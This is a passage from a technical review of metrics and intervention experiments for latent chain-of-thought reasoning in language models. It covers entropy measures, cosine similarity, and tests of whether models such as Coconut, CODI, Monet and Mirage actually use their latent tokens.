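Unlike cosine similarity, readout entropy depends on the length of z. Suppose only two words are possible and z gives them scores of 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. Doubling z doubles the scores and lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits, although z and 2z have a cosine similarity of 1. Models that normalise the vector just before the output layer remove most of this effect.

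*Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a training method for models that answer questions about time series, such as heart recordings. Like CODI, it uses six latent tokens and matches hidden states at the start of the answer. The paper converts readout entropy into an effective number of candidate words, 2 to the power of the average entropy in bits. On one example, this number was about 22, or 4.5 bits per latent token. When the model wrote out its reasoning for the same example, one word dominated at nearly all of the 140 steps.

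A readout can have an effective number of 22 without there being 22 plausible words. For example, it would score 22 if it gave half its probability to one word and spread the rest evenly over 121 others. Lapras's training also doesn't require latent tokens to predict words, so some of the spread may come from reading the vectors through a layer that was never fitted to them. However, in the cases Chen and colleagues present, the text they decoded from the latent tokens was readable and on topic.

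They also tracked the model's probabilities for the possible answers, using one example per task. With latent tokens, a second answer kept a substantial share of the probability until late in the trajectory, whereas with written reasoning one answer usually had almost all of it from the first step. This is better evidence that the model keeps alternatives open, because the distribution is over the possible answers rather than the whole vocabulary.

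Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a larger measurement in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*. Their model, PLaT, has a planner that produces latent tokens and a separate decoder that turns each one into up to eight text tokens. They ran it on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and calculated the entropy of the first text token that the decoder would produce from each latent token. They left out the latent tokens from which the answer begins, which removed one question entirely. The other 1,318 questions had one to eight latent tokens each, so they stretched every trajectory to the same 20 points of progress before averaging.

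Wang and colleagues plot the result beside curves for Coconut, CODI and written reasoning, but the readouts differ. PLaT's decoder learned to turn latent tokens into text, while the figures for Coconut and CODI come from word distributions at latent steps that need not correspond to text. Wang and colleagues also reused older measurements for the other methods. Ranking the methods by entropy would therefore mean little, and they describe the other curves as reference points, not a matched comparison.

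The entropy of the first text token can also leave out uncertainty about later tokens. In the problem about Natalia's clips, "48 / 2" and "48 + 24" both start with 48. If a latent token left the decoder evenly split between these two continuations, the first token would have an entropy of 0 bits and the whole continuation an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy of the first token is never higher than that of the whole continuation.

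The PLaT researchers sampled ten continuations at each point and found 4.6 different ones on average, of which a language model judged 4.3 valid. PLaT's planner is deterministic, so all ten came from the same latent trajectory, and their variety is no evidence about differences between questions.

PLaT's accuracy is consistent with this spread. With Llama 3.2 1B, PLaT answered 80.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of 128 sampled responses, compared with 72.4% for CODI. But a single sampled response from PLaT was correct only 36.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for CODI.

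### Entropy that comes from the training target

High readout entropy can simply mean that the model has learned its targets. *A\*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps some steps of a written solution as text and replaces each of the others with one latent token. The target for that latent token is a distribution that splits probability equally among the text tokens of the replaced step. If the step is "48 / 2 = 24" and each number and symbol is one token, each of the five tokens gets a probability of 1/5.

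Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target t and the readout p:

−Σ t(v) log₂ p(v) = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal, so the loss is lowest when p equals t. A perfectly trained model with no uncertainty about the step therefore still has a readout entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The next step, "48 + 24 = 72", would give the same entropy because it also has five different tokens. A longer step would usually give higher entropy, even if the model's uncertainty about the step were the same.

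Xu and colleagues found higher entropy at latent positions than at text positions in models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and they attribute the difference mainly to these broad targets. When they trained the larger model without these targets, its average accuracy on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 94.5% to 72.5%. But the higher entropy does not explain the benefit of the targets, since any model that fitted them well would have high entropy.

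### Soft tokens and superposition

Much of the interest in readout entropy comes from the idea of superposition, in which one hidden state encodes several candidate next steps. A model commits to one step when it writes a word, but a hidden state can in principle keep several open. *The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested whether this happens.

Their first experiments used Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. At each step it feeds back a "soft token", a probability-weighted average of word embeddings like the one LT-Tuning mixes into its latent tokens. The researchers ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 competition mathematics problems, once with soft tokens and once with ordinary ones. At every fiftieth step they passed the hidden states of five layers through the output layer and calculated the entropy.

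The two entropy profiles, measured across the layers at one position rather than along the trajectory, were almost identical. Entropy was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last layer. The researchers argue that soft tokens should have produced higher entropy throughout if the model had carried several candidates through its layers.

Different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, a readout that assigns all its probability to 24 has zero entropy, as does one that assigns it all to 72. The two runs could also have produced different text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore replaced a single soft token with the embedding of its most likely word and compared the hidden states directly. The hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and the divergence between the middle-layer readouts was only about 0.0001.

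Part of the explanation is that the soft tokens were hardly mixed before they reached the first layer. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 nats in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. For comparison, a blend of 96% one word and 4% another has an entropy of 0.17 nats. The typical soft token was nearly an ordinary token, so there was little superposition for the layers to discard. The standard deviation was 0.34 nats, however, so some tokens were much more mixed than the average. Repeating the comparison on those tokens alone would be a stronger test of whether the layers discard alternatives.

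When entropy was high, the alternative predictions tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks rather than the key entities in the problem, so high entropy was not a sign of competing solutions either.

### Spectral entropy

Spectral entropy does not involve words. It describes how many directions a set of vectors fills. For the K latent tokens of one trajectory, it starts from the matrix of cosine similarities between steps. Dividing the matrix by K gives eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K that are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the tokens' squared length that lies along one of K perpendicular directions, after scaling every token to length 1. The spectral entropy is

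−Σ λₖ log₂ λₖ

The entropy is 0 if all the tokens lie along one line and log₂ K if all K tokens are perpendicular to each other. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, between 1 and K.

A variant called the entropy of order 2 replaces the formula with −log₂ Σ λₖ². It has a direct link to the cosines, because the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries:

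Σ λₖ² = (1/K²) × sum of cos²(zₖ, zₗ) over all k and l

The effective number of directions is 1 divided by this sum, so

effective number = K² / (sum of cos²(zₖ, zₗ) over all k and l)

For six latent tokens with a cosine of 0.97 between every pair, the squared entries of the cosine matrix sum to 6 + 30 × 0.9409 = 34.23, so the effective number of directions is 36/34.23 = 1.05. The ordinary spectral entropy gives 1.17 because it puts more weight on small eigenvalues. Researchers should therefore state which order of entropy they use.

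The same formula also applies to CODI, whose six tokens alternate between two states. It gives 36/13.85 = 2.6 directions when each pair's similarity is replaced by the average within or between the odd and even groups. This describes the trajectory better than the low similarity between neighbouring steps, which made it look varied.

Squaring the cosines makes a vector and its exact opposite count as one direction. A trajectory that alternated between z and −z would have an effective number of 1, even though neighbouring tokens had a cosine similarity of −1. A strong common direction also lowers spectral entropy and raises cosine similarity, and subtracting the mean removes that effect.

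High spectral entropy does not show that the tokens depend on the question, and neither does low within-sample similarity. A model that produced the same six perpendicular vectors for every question would still reach the maximum entropy, which corresponds to six directions.

### Correct and incorrect trajectories

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) asked whether the entropy of latent states differs between correct and incorrect reasoning. They studied Huginn-3.5B, which applies the same block of layers 32 times before it produces text. At each step, its state is a matrix with one vector for every output token. The process starts from random noise, so one question can lead to many trajectories, some ending in correct answers and others in incorrect ones.

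Correct trajectories had consistently higher entropy than incorrect ones on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. The difference was small in the first steps and became clearer later. Correct trajectories also had consistently lower effective rank, another measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. Du and colleagues interpret the two results together as a sign that correct trajectories contain richer information with less noise.

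This combination is odd at first sight. In its usual definition, effective rank is the exponential of a spectral entropy. If both figures came from the same eigenvalues, they would have to rise and fall together. They can disagree if they treat the vectors differently, for example if only one of them subtracts the mean:

| Vectors | Directions without centring | Directions with centring |
|---|---|---|
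| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 1, 0), (10, −0.5, 0.87), (10, −0.5, −0.87) | 1.02 | 2 |

The set that looks more varied before centring is less varied after centring. "Higher entropy" and "lower rank" may therefore both describe a weaker common direction rather than two separate strengths of correct reasoning.

Part of the gap between correct and incorrect trajectories could also reflect problem difficulty, because the researchers calculated these metrics from all the samples in each dataset, and easy problems supply more of the correct trajectories. If the entropy covers the vectors for the different output tokens, it may also vary with output length. Comparing correct and incorrect trajectories for the same problem, with outputs matched for length, would remove both differences.

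Du and colleagues plotted trajectories for individual problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts. In these examples, the correct trajectories were more compact than the incorrect ones. Correct reasoning thus went with higher entropy within a latent state but less variation between repeated attempts, so more spread does not always mean better reasoning.

A classifier trained on the trajectories predicted correctness well, which shows that they carry relevant information. Its area under the ROC curve was close to 1.0 on SVAMP and around 0.8 on MBPP. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct trajectory above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the classifier received the latent states themselves, so its success does not show that entropy alone would have been enough to predict correctness.

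### Differential entropy

Some models sample each latent token from a probability distribution instead of computing it deterministically. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation depend on the question and the earlier latent tokens. They train the model to sample each trajectory with probability proportional to a reward that favors correct answers and fewer steps. The training also gives more weight to the parts of a trajectory where the Gaussian has high entropy.

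For a continuous distribution with density q, the relevant quantity is the differential entropy, −∫ q(z) log₂ q(z) dz. A Gaussian with independent entries has a differential entropy of

Σⱼ log₂(4.13 σⱼ)

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of entry j. The mean does not appear in the formula, so moving the whole distribution to a different place changes nothing. An entry with a standard deviation of 1 contributes 2.05 bits, one with 0.242 contributes nothing, and one with less contributes a negative amount. As the noise disappears, the entropy goes to minus infinity, which is why differential entropy cannot be used to compare this model with a deterministic one such as Coconut.

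Differential entropy depends on the scale of the vectors. Suppose a model doubles every latent token, including the noise, and the next layer halves its input. The model behaves exactly as before, but each entry now adds one more bit of entropy. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so the entropy of each latent token would rise by 4,096 bits.

Zou and colleagues report the average entropy per step for their method, LTF, and for two others that sample their latent tokens, CoLaR and ReGuLaR. All used Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracies are averages over three sets of questions:

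| Method | Average entropy (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 0.013 ± 0.009 | 71.0% |
| ReGuLaR | 0.019 ± 0.002 | 74.4% |
| LTF | 0.024 ± 0.003 | 77.1% |
| LTF without entropy weighting | 0.030 ± 0.006 | not reported |

They infer that entropy has a useful range, below which trajectories collapse into overly deterministic patterns and above which they become too random to be reliable.

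The idea is reasonable, but four averages are weak evidence for it. Only the version without entropy weighting supports the upper limit, and its interval overlaps that of full LTF. The accuracy comparison for that version comes from a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, where the weighting raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.7%. The methods also train their latent tokens differently, so their accuracies may differ for reasons unrelated to noise.

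The scale is also unclear, because the paper gives neither a unit nor numerical bounds for the range. If the figures are in nats per entry, they correspond to a typical standard deviation of 0.245 for CoLaR and 0.249 for the version at the top of the range, a difference of less than 2%. If they are totals over thousands of entries, the difference is even smaller. A threshold on this scale could not be transferred to a model with longer or shorter latent tokens.

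Zou and colleagues describe higher entropy as a sign that a trajectory carries more information, and they attribute low entropy to concentrated eigenvalues. That explanation fits spectral entropy, but their formula measures the entropy of one latent token given everything before it, which is the amount of noise. More noise means less information about the input, as with the noisy codes of a VAE. With a signal variance of 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 3 adds 0.79 bits of differential entropy and cuts the information from 0.50 to 0.21 bits.

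Noise can still be useful because it lets the model generate several trajectories for the same question. With the 1-billion-parameter model, sampling ten trajectories instead of one raised LTF's accuracy from 59.7% to 62.1%. This benefit comes from differences between attempts at one question, which is separate from how much the latent tokens differ between questions.

### Entropy over explanations and image regions

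For latent tokens that deal with images, a distribution over words may not reflect how the hidden state depends on the image. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, note that a word can be easy to predict from grammar alone even if the hidden state behind it depends on several parts of an image. They define two alternatives for their model, RIS, which produces five latent tokens, then a short full answer, then the final answer. During training, the early latent tokens must predict the location and description of relevant image regions, and any spare ones learn only from the answer.

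One of the two measures covers competing explanations. For each question, a separate model generates several explanations that lead to the correct answer, with every step tied to a region of the image. A small trained network converts the latent token into a vector that can be compared with the descriptions of these steps. A softmax turns the cosine similarities into probabilities, and adding up the probabilities of an explanation's steps gives that explanation's share, Pₘ. For M explanations, the normalised entropy is

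−Σ Pₘ log Pₘ / log M

A value near 1 means the latent token is about equally compatible with every explanation. But the measure also depends on how the explanations are written. If all the similarities are equal, an explanation with four steps gets twice the share of one with two steps. And if two explanations cite the same regions, a latent token will resemble both even if it doesn't represent two alternatives.

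Cui and colleagues base their curve on their other measure, which also works for ordinary text tokens. They mask one relevant image region at a time and calculate the hidden state's sensitivity to that region as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the states with and without it. They then divide each sensitivity by the sum of all the sensitivities to get a distribution over regions, and divide the entropy of that distribution by its maximum possible value.

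Suppose the question is whether a cup is to the left of a laptop, and the third region contains a lamp. If masking either the cup or the laptop changes the latent token by 0.02 and masking the lamp changes nothing, the distribution is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Its entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 1.58, which gives a normalized entropy of 0.63. Sensitivities a hundred times smaller would give the same value, although the latent token would hardly depend on the image. The researchers therefore multiply the normalized entropy by S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the sensitivities and α is the median of such sums. With α = 0.04, the result is 0.32 for the sensitive token and 0.006 for the insensitive one.

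In RIS, this entropy was high for the trained latent tokens and slightly higher for the spare ones, then fell through the full answer to the final answer. Cui and colleagues take the high values as evidence that the latent tokens keep many possibilities open. But a single explanation needs both the cup and the laptop, so high entropy here may reflect combining evidence rather than choosing between alternatives. Cui and colleagues do report that their two measures followed similar trends for latent tokens.

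The sum S is more informative than the entropy for judging whether a latent token depends on the input. A token that responded strongly to exactly one region would have zero entropy but still depend on the image.

### Entropy of the average minus average entropy

The entropy of individual latent tokens cannot reveal collapse across instances. Suppose that the model receives one of four equally likely questions, and that the latent token at some position gives "red" and "blue" a probability of 1/2 each for all of them. The readout entropy is always 1 bit, yet the readout carries no information about which question the model received. Now suppose that the token instead gives "red" for the first question, "blue" for the second, "green" for the third and "white" for the fourth, each with certainty. The entropy is then zero for every question, but the word identifies the question and so provides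 2 bits of information.

The quantity that separates these cases follows from the definition of mutual information. Let X be one of N equally likely instances, and let Y be a word drawn from that instance's readout pᵢ. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Without knowing the instance, the probability of a word is its average over all the readouts, p̄ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ, so H(Y) is the entropy of p̄. Once the instance is known, the word follows pᵢ, so H(Y|X) is the average of the individual entropies. Therefore

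I(X;Y) = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

The right side also equals the average divergence KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) of the readouts from their mean. It is never negative, it is zero only if all the readouts are the same, and it cannot exceed log₂ N. For the two cases above and two others, the values in bits are:

| Readouts for the four questions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
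| All certain of the same word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All split evenly between the same two words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each certain of its own word | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each split evenly between its own two words | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average entropy measures superposition, at least if the words stand for candidate steps, and the difference measures information about the instance. The table contains every combination of the two, so a model can lose superposition and keep information about the instance, or the reverse.

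Coconut provides an example of lost superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained it from GPT-2 on the ProsQA logic puzzles. In one puzzle, every dax is both a wug and a zug, all wugs are blickets, and the question is whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. A latent token in superposition might give equal weight to "wug" and "zug", the two possible next steps from "dax". But when the researchers read out the latent tokens and compared only the names in the puzzle, the correct final answer dominated from the start. The model had apparently reached "blicket" before any step-by-step search, and the same study found that it hardly needed its latent tokens. The correct answer changes from puzzle to puzzle, so these latent tokens still carried information about the instance even though they did not hold several candidates.

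In a small model trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, the latent tokens instead divided their weight between the correct next step and other possible next steps. These steps depend on the puzzle, so this model resembles the case in the last row of the table.

The entropy curves for PLaT, Soft Thinking and RIS are averages over instances, so they supply only the average-entropy term. If researchers saved the distributions from the same runs, they could average them, take the entropy of the result, and subtract the average entropy. For latent tokens that a model samples, the same subtraction works with differential entropy. Scale doesn't affect the difference, because doubling every vector adds the same amount to both terms.

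A positive difference is a lower bound on the information in the latent token, because drawing a word from the readout can lose information but not add any. A difference of zero is less conclusive, because two latent tokens with identical readouts may still differ along directions that the output layer ignores but the model's other layers can use.

The difference can also be split by task. Suppose two questions about colour give the readouts "red" and "blue", and two questions about number give "two" and "three", each with certainty. The total is again 2 bits. Averaging the readouts within each task and applying the formula to the two averages gives 1 bit, which is the information about the task. The remaining bit distinguishes questions of the same type, and would be missing if the latent tokens encoded only the task.

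## Whether similar states show that no reasoning takes place

Li and colleagues conclude from their study of Monet, LVR and Mirage that latent tokens behave more like placeholders than like carriers of reasoning. Part of their case is that the tokens are so alike. Spelled out in full, the argument from similarity has four steps:

1. The latent tokens are nearly the same for every instance.
2. So they hold little information about the instance.
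3. So the model does no work specific to the instance at the latent positions.
4. So the model does not reason at those positions.

Latent tokens are nearly identical in some models, such as Mirage, though a common direction can make them look more uniform than they are. But nearly identical vectors can still hold readable information, and a model can process the question at a position even if the vectors that enter and leave it never change. Similarity alone therefore doesn't show that no reasoning takes place. That may still be true, but it needs separate evidence. Li and colleagues accept that similar latent tokens might help with the answer, and they tested this by changing the tokens.

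### Reading nearly identical latent tokens

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish two kinds of latent token, which it did with 97% accuracy. It also distinguished two kinds it had not been trained on with 89% accuracy, even though the mean cosine similarity between the kinds was above 0.99. A two-way distinction takes only one bit, and reasoning about a question usually takes more, but similar vectors can hold more than one bit. For example, the reference latents for Viveiros and colleagues' rotated-shape puzzles have a similarity of 0.90 and support 86% accuracy.

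High similarity therefore leaves open how much information the latent tokens hold, which has to be tested by trying to read that information. Li and colleagues ran Monet on questions from V\*Bench and saved its latent tokens. They then wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same image regions, each about a different attribute of the object. If the original question was about the colour of a cup, for example, a new one might be about its shape. Monet had to answer the new questions from the saved latent tokens alone, and it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question. With the original image, accuracy was 76.67% (23 of the 30 questions).

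This is evidence that Monet's latent tokens are not a general record of the image region, but weaker evidence that they lack what the original question required. A latent token that encoded only "the cup is red" would be enough to answer an original question about color, but not a later one about shape. Monet had also never learned to answer from latent tokens without an image, so it may have failed to use information they contained. A probe trained to predict the answer to the original question would avoid both problems and could use far more than 30 questions.

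### Work that the fed-back vector does not show

At a latent position, the first layer receives one vector and the last layer outputs another. Every layer takes in information from the question and stores its result where later positions can attend to it. These intermediate results need not appear in the output vector.

A two-layer toy model shows how this could work. It adds two numbers, and the input at its latent position is always (1, 0). In layer 1, the latent position attends equally to the two numbers in the question, doubles their average and writes the result into its second entry. In layer 2, the answer position attends to the latent position and copies that entry. Also in layer 2, the latent position resets its second entry to zero.

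| State at the latent position | Question: 48 + 24 | Question: 30 + 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 72) | (1, 42) |
| After layer 2 (fed back) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The vectors that enter and leave this position have a cross-sample similarity of exactly 1, so they carry no information about the question. Yet the model did the addition here, and its answer depends on the result. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never give a language model the same final state, so perfect erasure is unrealistic. But a trained model could nearly erase the sum, and the similarity would then be close to 1.

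Real models have plenty of room to store such intermediate results. For each position, every layer stores a key, which determines how much attention the position receives, and a value, which contains the information the position passes on. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 entries per vector, so it stores 18,432 numbers per position, 24 times as many as the latent token contains.

Some researchers deliberately add positions with uninformative inputs to a model's sequence. Goyal and colleagues trained language models with pause tokens in 2023, and Pfau and colleagues studied similar "filler" tokens in 2024. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe these as blank tokens that a model can use to store intermediate computations.

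The pause variant of Coconut applied the idea to latent reasoning. On GSM8K, with GPT-2, it scored 7.6 points higher than a model that answered immediately, while Coconut scored 17.6 points higher. The extra positions may not explain the pause variant's gain, however, because the variant, unlike the model that answered immediately, was also trained on written solutions in stages.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two controls that help separate these causes. The first keeps Coconut's format and training stages but replaces the previous hidden state with a learned vector for each position. The second keeps the loop but changes the order in which training samples the stages. If a pattern in Coconut's hidden states also appears in the first control, which has no loop, it can't be evidence of reasoning through the loop.

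Uninformative latent tokens do restrict the kind of work a model can do. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. During latent reasoning, it can return to the first layer only in the vector that the loop feeds back. If that vector carries no information about the question, every route from the question to the first word of the answer passes through each layer at most once, so through at most 12 layers in GPT-2. With six informative latent tokens, the longest route passes through 84 layers, 12 for each latent token and 12 for that first word.

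Identical latent tokens can thus give a model more room for parallel work, but not a longer chain of steps. Nearly identical tokens might give it both, if the layers can use the small differences. Similar vectors therefore don't show that the model does no work specific to the question. But if the latent tokens carry no usable information about the question, the model cannot be reasoning step by step through the loop.

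### Replacing the latent tokens in Monet and Mirage

Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with the same vector, across all positions and questions. They also trained the same base model on Monet's data after replacing each helper image with a fixed placeholder token. The table gives accuracy in percent. HR-Bench-4K is a set of questions about high-resolution images.

| | V\*Bench | HR-Bench-4K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
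|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 76.4 | 68.0 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 82.7 | 71.1 | 46.9 |
| Monet with one shared vector | 83.3 | 70.1 | 46.2 |
| Trained with a fixed placeholder | 82.7 | 72.5 | 46.1 |

The shared vector changed Monet's accuracy by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 points. The gain was on V\*Bench, which has 191 questions, so it is a difference of one question. Monet kept most of its advantage over its base model, so that part can't come from image-specific information in its latent tokens. The placeholder model did about as well as Monet, even though Monet also had reinforcement learning. Both models write part of their reasoning in words, and training to do so may explain much of the improvement.

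Accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers change. When Zhang and colleagues swapped latent tokens between exam questions, the accuracy of the model based on LLaMA 3 8B hardly changed, but 17.9% of its answers did. Across their four models, the share of changed answers ranged from 7.8% to 23.1%. The latent tokens evidently influenced some answers without improving overall accuracy. These models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, which did little to prepare them to use it well on exam questions.

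For Mirage, Li and colleagues tried four replacements on its spatial-planning problems. They scaled the noise to match the mean and standard deviation of the original latent tokens. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Latent tokens | Mirage after the matching phase | Mirage after the text-only phase |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One fixed vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Its own plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
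| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values close to zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The one large loss, 41.5 points, occurred because vectors close to zero made the fully trained model repeat itself. Noise, which contained no more information about the problem than those vectors, caused a loss of only 0.8 points. The model needed vectors of a normal size at the latent positions, but not the ones it had produced for that problem. If Li and colleagues had tried only values close to zero, they might have concluded that Mirage depended heavily on its latent tokens.

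All of these interventions left the latent positions in place, so the layers could still attend to the image and question from those positions. Swapping latent tokens in the toy model would not change its answers either, because its latent tokens are all the same. The results show that Monet and Mirage hardly need the content of their latent tokens, but the positions themselves may still contribute to the answers. To test whether they do, researchers have to remove the positions or stop later ones from attending to them.

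### The comparison with written reasoning

Li and colleagues also intervened on CapImagine, their model that describes in words what a helper image would show. After CapImagine answered a question, they deleted the answer and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite the description so that it led to a wrong conclusion. CapImagine then answered again from the altered text. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V\*Bench and from 74.1% to 24.0% on HR-Bench-4K.

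CapImagine's accuracy changed far more than Monet's, which moved by half a point, but the two interventions did different things. The shared vector removed information without favouring any answer, while the rewritten text favoured a wrong one. A model that loses the sentence "the cup is red" can still use the image, but changing the sentence to "the cup is blue" gives the model false evidence. CapImagine's accuracy dropped below random guessing, which a loss of information alone would not explain.

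The experiment shows that CapImagine's answers depend on its descriptions, but the 63.4 points measure how badly false text misleads the model and are weak evidence of how much true text helps it. Li and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions with a placeholder token in place of the descriptions, which gives a better estimate of that benefit. This version scored 82.7% on V\*Bench and 74.1% on HR-Bench-4K, so the descriptions added about three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other.

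A matched test would make the same change to written and latent reasoning, for example by giving CapImagine one fixed description for every image. Zhang and colleagues did make the same change to both when they swapped latent tokens and written reasoning between exam questions. Swapping the written reasoning changed between 53% and 75% of answers. For two of the four models, accuracy fell to about 25%, as expected on four-option questions if the models had copied the other question's answer from the swapped text. Written reasoning often ends by stating its answer, and latent tokens may have no equivalent, so the same change can still test the two kinds of reasoning unequally.

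### Matched changes in four vision-language models

Luo and colleagues designed their tests with this problem in mind. They examined Mirage, Monet and two other models that mix text with latent tokens, SkiLa and CoVT, on 100 examples each. For every example they recorded the model's full response. They then fed it back to the model and measured the log-probability of the answer the model had given. Next they altered either the latent tokens or the written reasoning, left everything else in place, and measured the log-probability again. There were three kinds of alteration:

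- Drop removes the content.
- Cross replaces it with the corresponding content from another example.
- Shuffle rearranges the blocks within a response.

The text drop removed only the text between latent blocks. It kept the opening plan and the closing sentence, because the closing sentence often reveals the answer. This was impossible for Monet, which produces a single latent block and so has no text between blocks. Monet's text drop removed all the written reasoning, so its comparison is not matched.

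In most conditions, altering the text lowered the answer's log-probability considerably more than altering the latent tokens did. For Mirage, Luo and colleagues also fitted a straight line that predicts the log-probability after the change from the log-probability before it. They interpret a slope close to 1 as a sign that the change had little effect.

| Alteration | Slope, latent tokens | Slope, text | Examples |
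|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.87 | 0.59 | 39 |
| Cross | 0.94 | 0.92 | 100 |
| Shuffle | 0.93 | 0.68 | 39 |

The slope is a poor measure of damage. An alteration that made every answer ten times less likely would lower every natural log-probability by 2.3 and leave the slope at exactly 1. Luo and colleagues noticed a nearly uniform shift like this in a later Cross test. The average drop in log-probability does measure such shifts, and it supports their conclusion in most conditions.

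Cross is the most relevant alteration for the argument from similarity, because it changes only which instance the content comes from. It is also the one where the slopes for latent tokens and text hardly differ. Either Mirage made little use of instance-specific content in its text as well as in its latent tokens, or the slope does not reflect a uniform loss.

Feeding back a recorded response can also hide a latent token's indirect effects. Suppose a latent token leads the model to write "the path turns left". If the researchers drop the token but keep that sentence, the answer may not change, even though it depended indirectly on the token. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they altered the first latent block and let the model regenerate everything after it. They stopped later positions from attending to the block rather than deleting it, because the model could have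 produced a new one after a deletion.

They ran this test on a model trained with Mirage's recipe. Altering the latent block changed 15% to 17% of the model's answers but did not lower its 52% accuracy. Blocking attention also cuts off anything the layers computed at those positions, as in the toy model. The first latent block therefore did not improve this model's accuracy, either through its vectors or through that computation. This is much better evidence for the conclusion of the four-step argument than any similarity score.

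Yet models of this kind often do better than their base models. Luo and colleagues suggest that latent blocks may help by adding computation, as pause tokens do, or by dividing the response into steps. Training on helper images may also change how the model attends to the original image. Their tests do not distinguish between these explanations. Luo and colleagues call the added computation serial, but if the latent tokens carry no usable information forward, it can only be parallel.

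Training can also make a model's answers depend more on its latent tokens. Luo and colleagues' method, AnchorSim, penalises a model for making the same predictions with and without access to its latent tokens. After this training, altering the first latent block in the regeneration test changed 29% to 37% of answers and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, from 60%. The training rewards any difference in predictions, so more changed answers are expected. The drop in accuracy is more informative because it shows that the latent block had been helping. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 59.7% before the training to 62.4% after it.

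### Logic and arithmetic in Coconut and CODI

For text-only models, the result depends strongly on the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the latent tokens from a Coconut model based on GPT-2 and had it answer ProsQA puzzles from the question alone. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 96.6%, so the model could solve nearly all the puzzles without any computation at the latent positions.

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared logic with arithmetic. After latent reasoning had finished, they added random noise more than a hundred times as long as the latent tokens and let the model answer. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the noise.

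| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | ProsQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100.0 → 99.6 |

Noise hardly affected accuracy on the logic puzzles, except in Coconut with GPT-2, but it lowered every model's arithmetic accuracy by at least 16 points. When Cui and colleagues set the number of latent tokens to zero, CODI with Llama still solved around 30% of the arithmetic problems. It apparently gets about half of its correct answers directly from the question and needs its latent tokens for the rest. The latent tokens of CODI's GPT-2 version largely alternate between two states, but they must still contribute to its answers, because accuracy fell by almost 35 points without usable ones.

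Noise this strong may disrupt the model's ability to answer as well as remove information. When Cui and colleagues also added it to written reasoning, at the last token before the answer, Llama's accuracy on ProsQA fell to 0.4%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Some of the loss in arithmetic could come from similar disruption.

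A gentler intervention gives the same contrast between tasks. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* replaced each latent token with the average latent token at its position, which removes only the part specific to the question. It concludes that the latent tokens hold useful information about the problem on GSM8K-Aug, but not on ProsQA or ProntoQA. The part that varies between arithmetic problems therefore matters, even though it may be small. Coconut's latent tokens for different arithmetic problems looked almost identical in the LT-Tuning plot, but that plot came from a separately trained model, so the two results can't be combined directly.

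Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI with three base models each. They set each of the six latent tokens to zero, one at a time, and let the model recompute the later ones. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the share was mostly below 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and answers changed less often with stronger base models.

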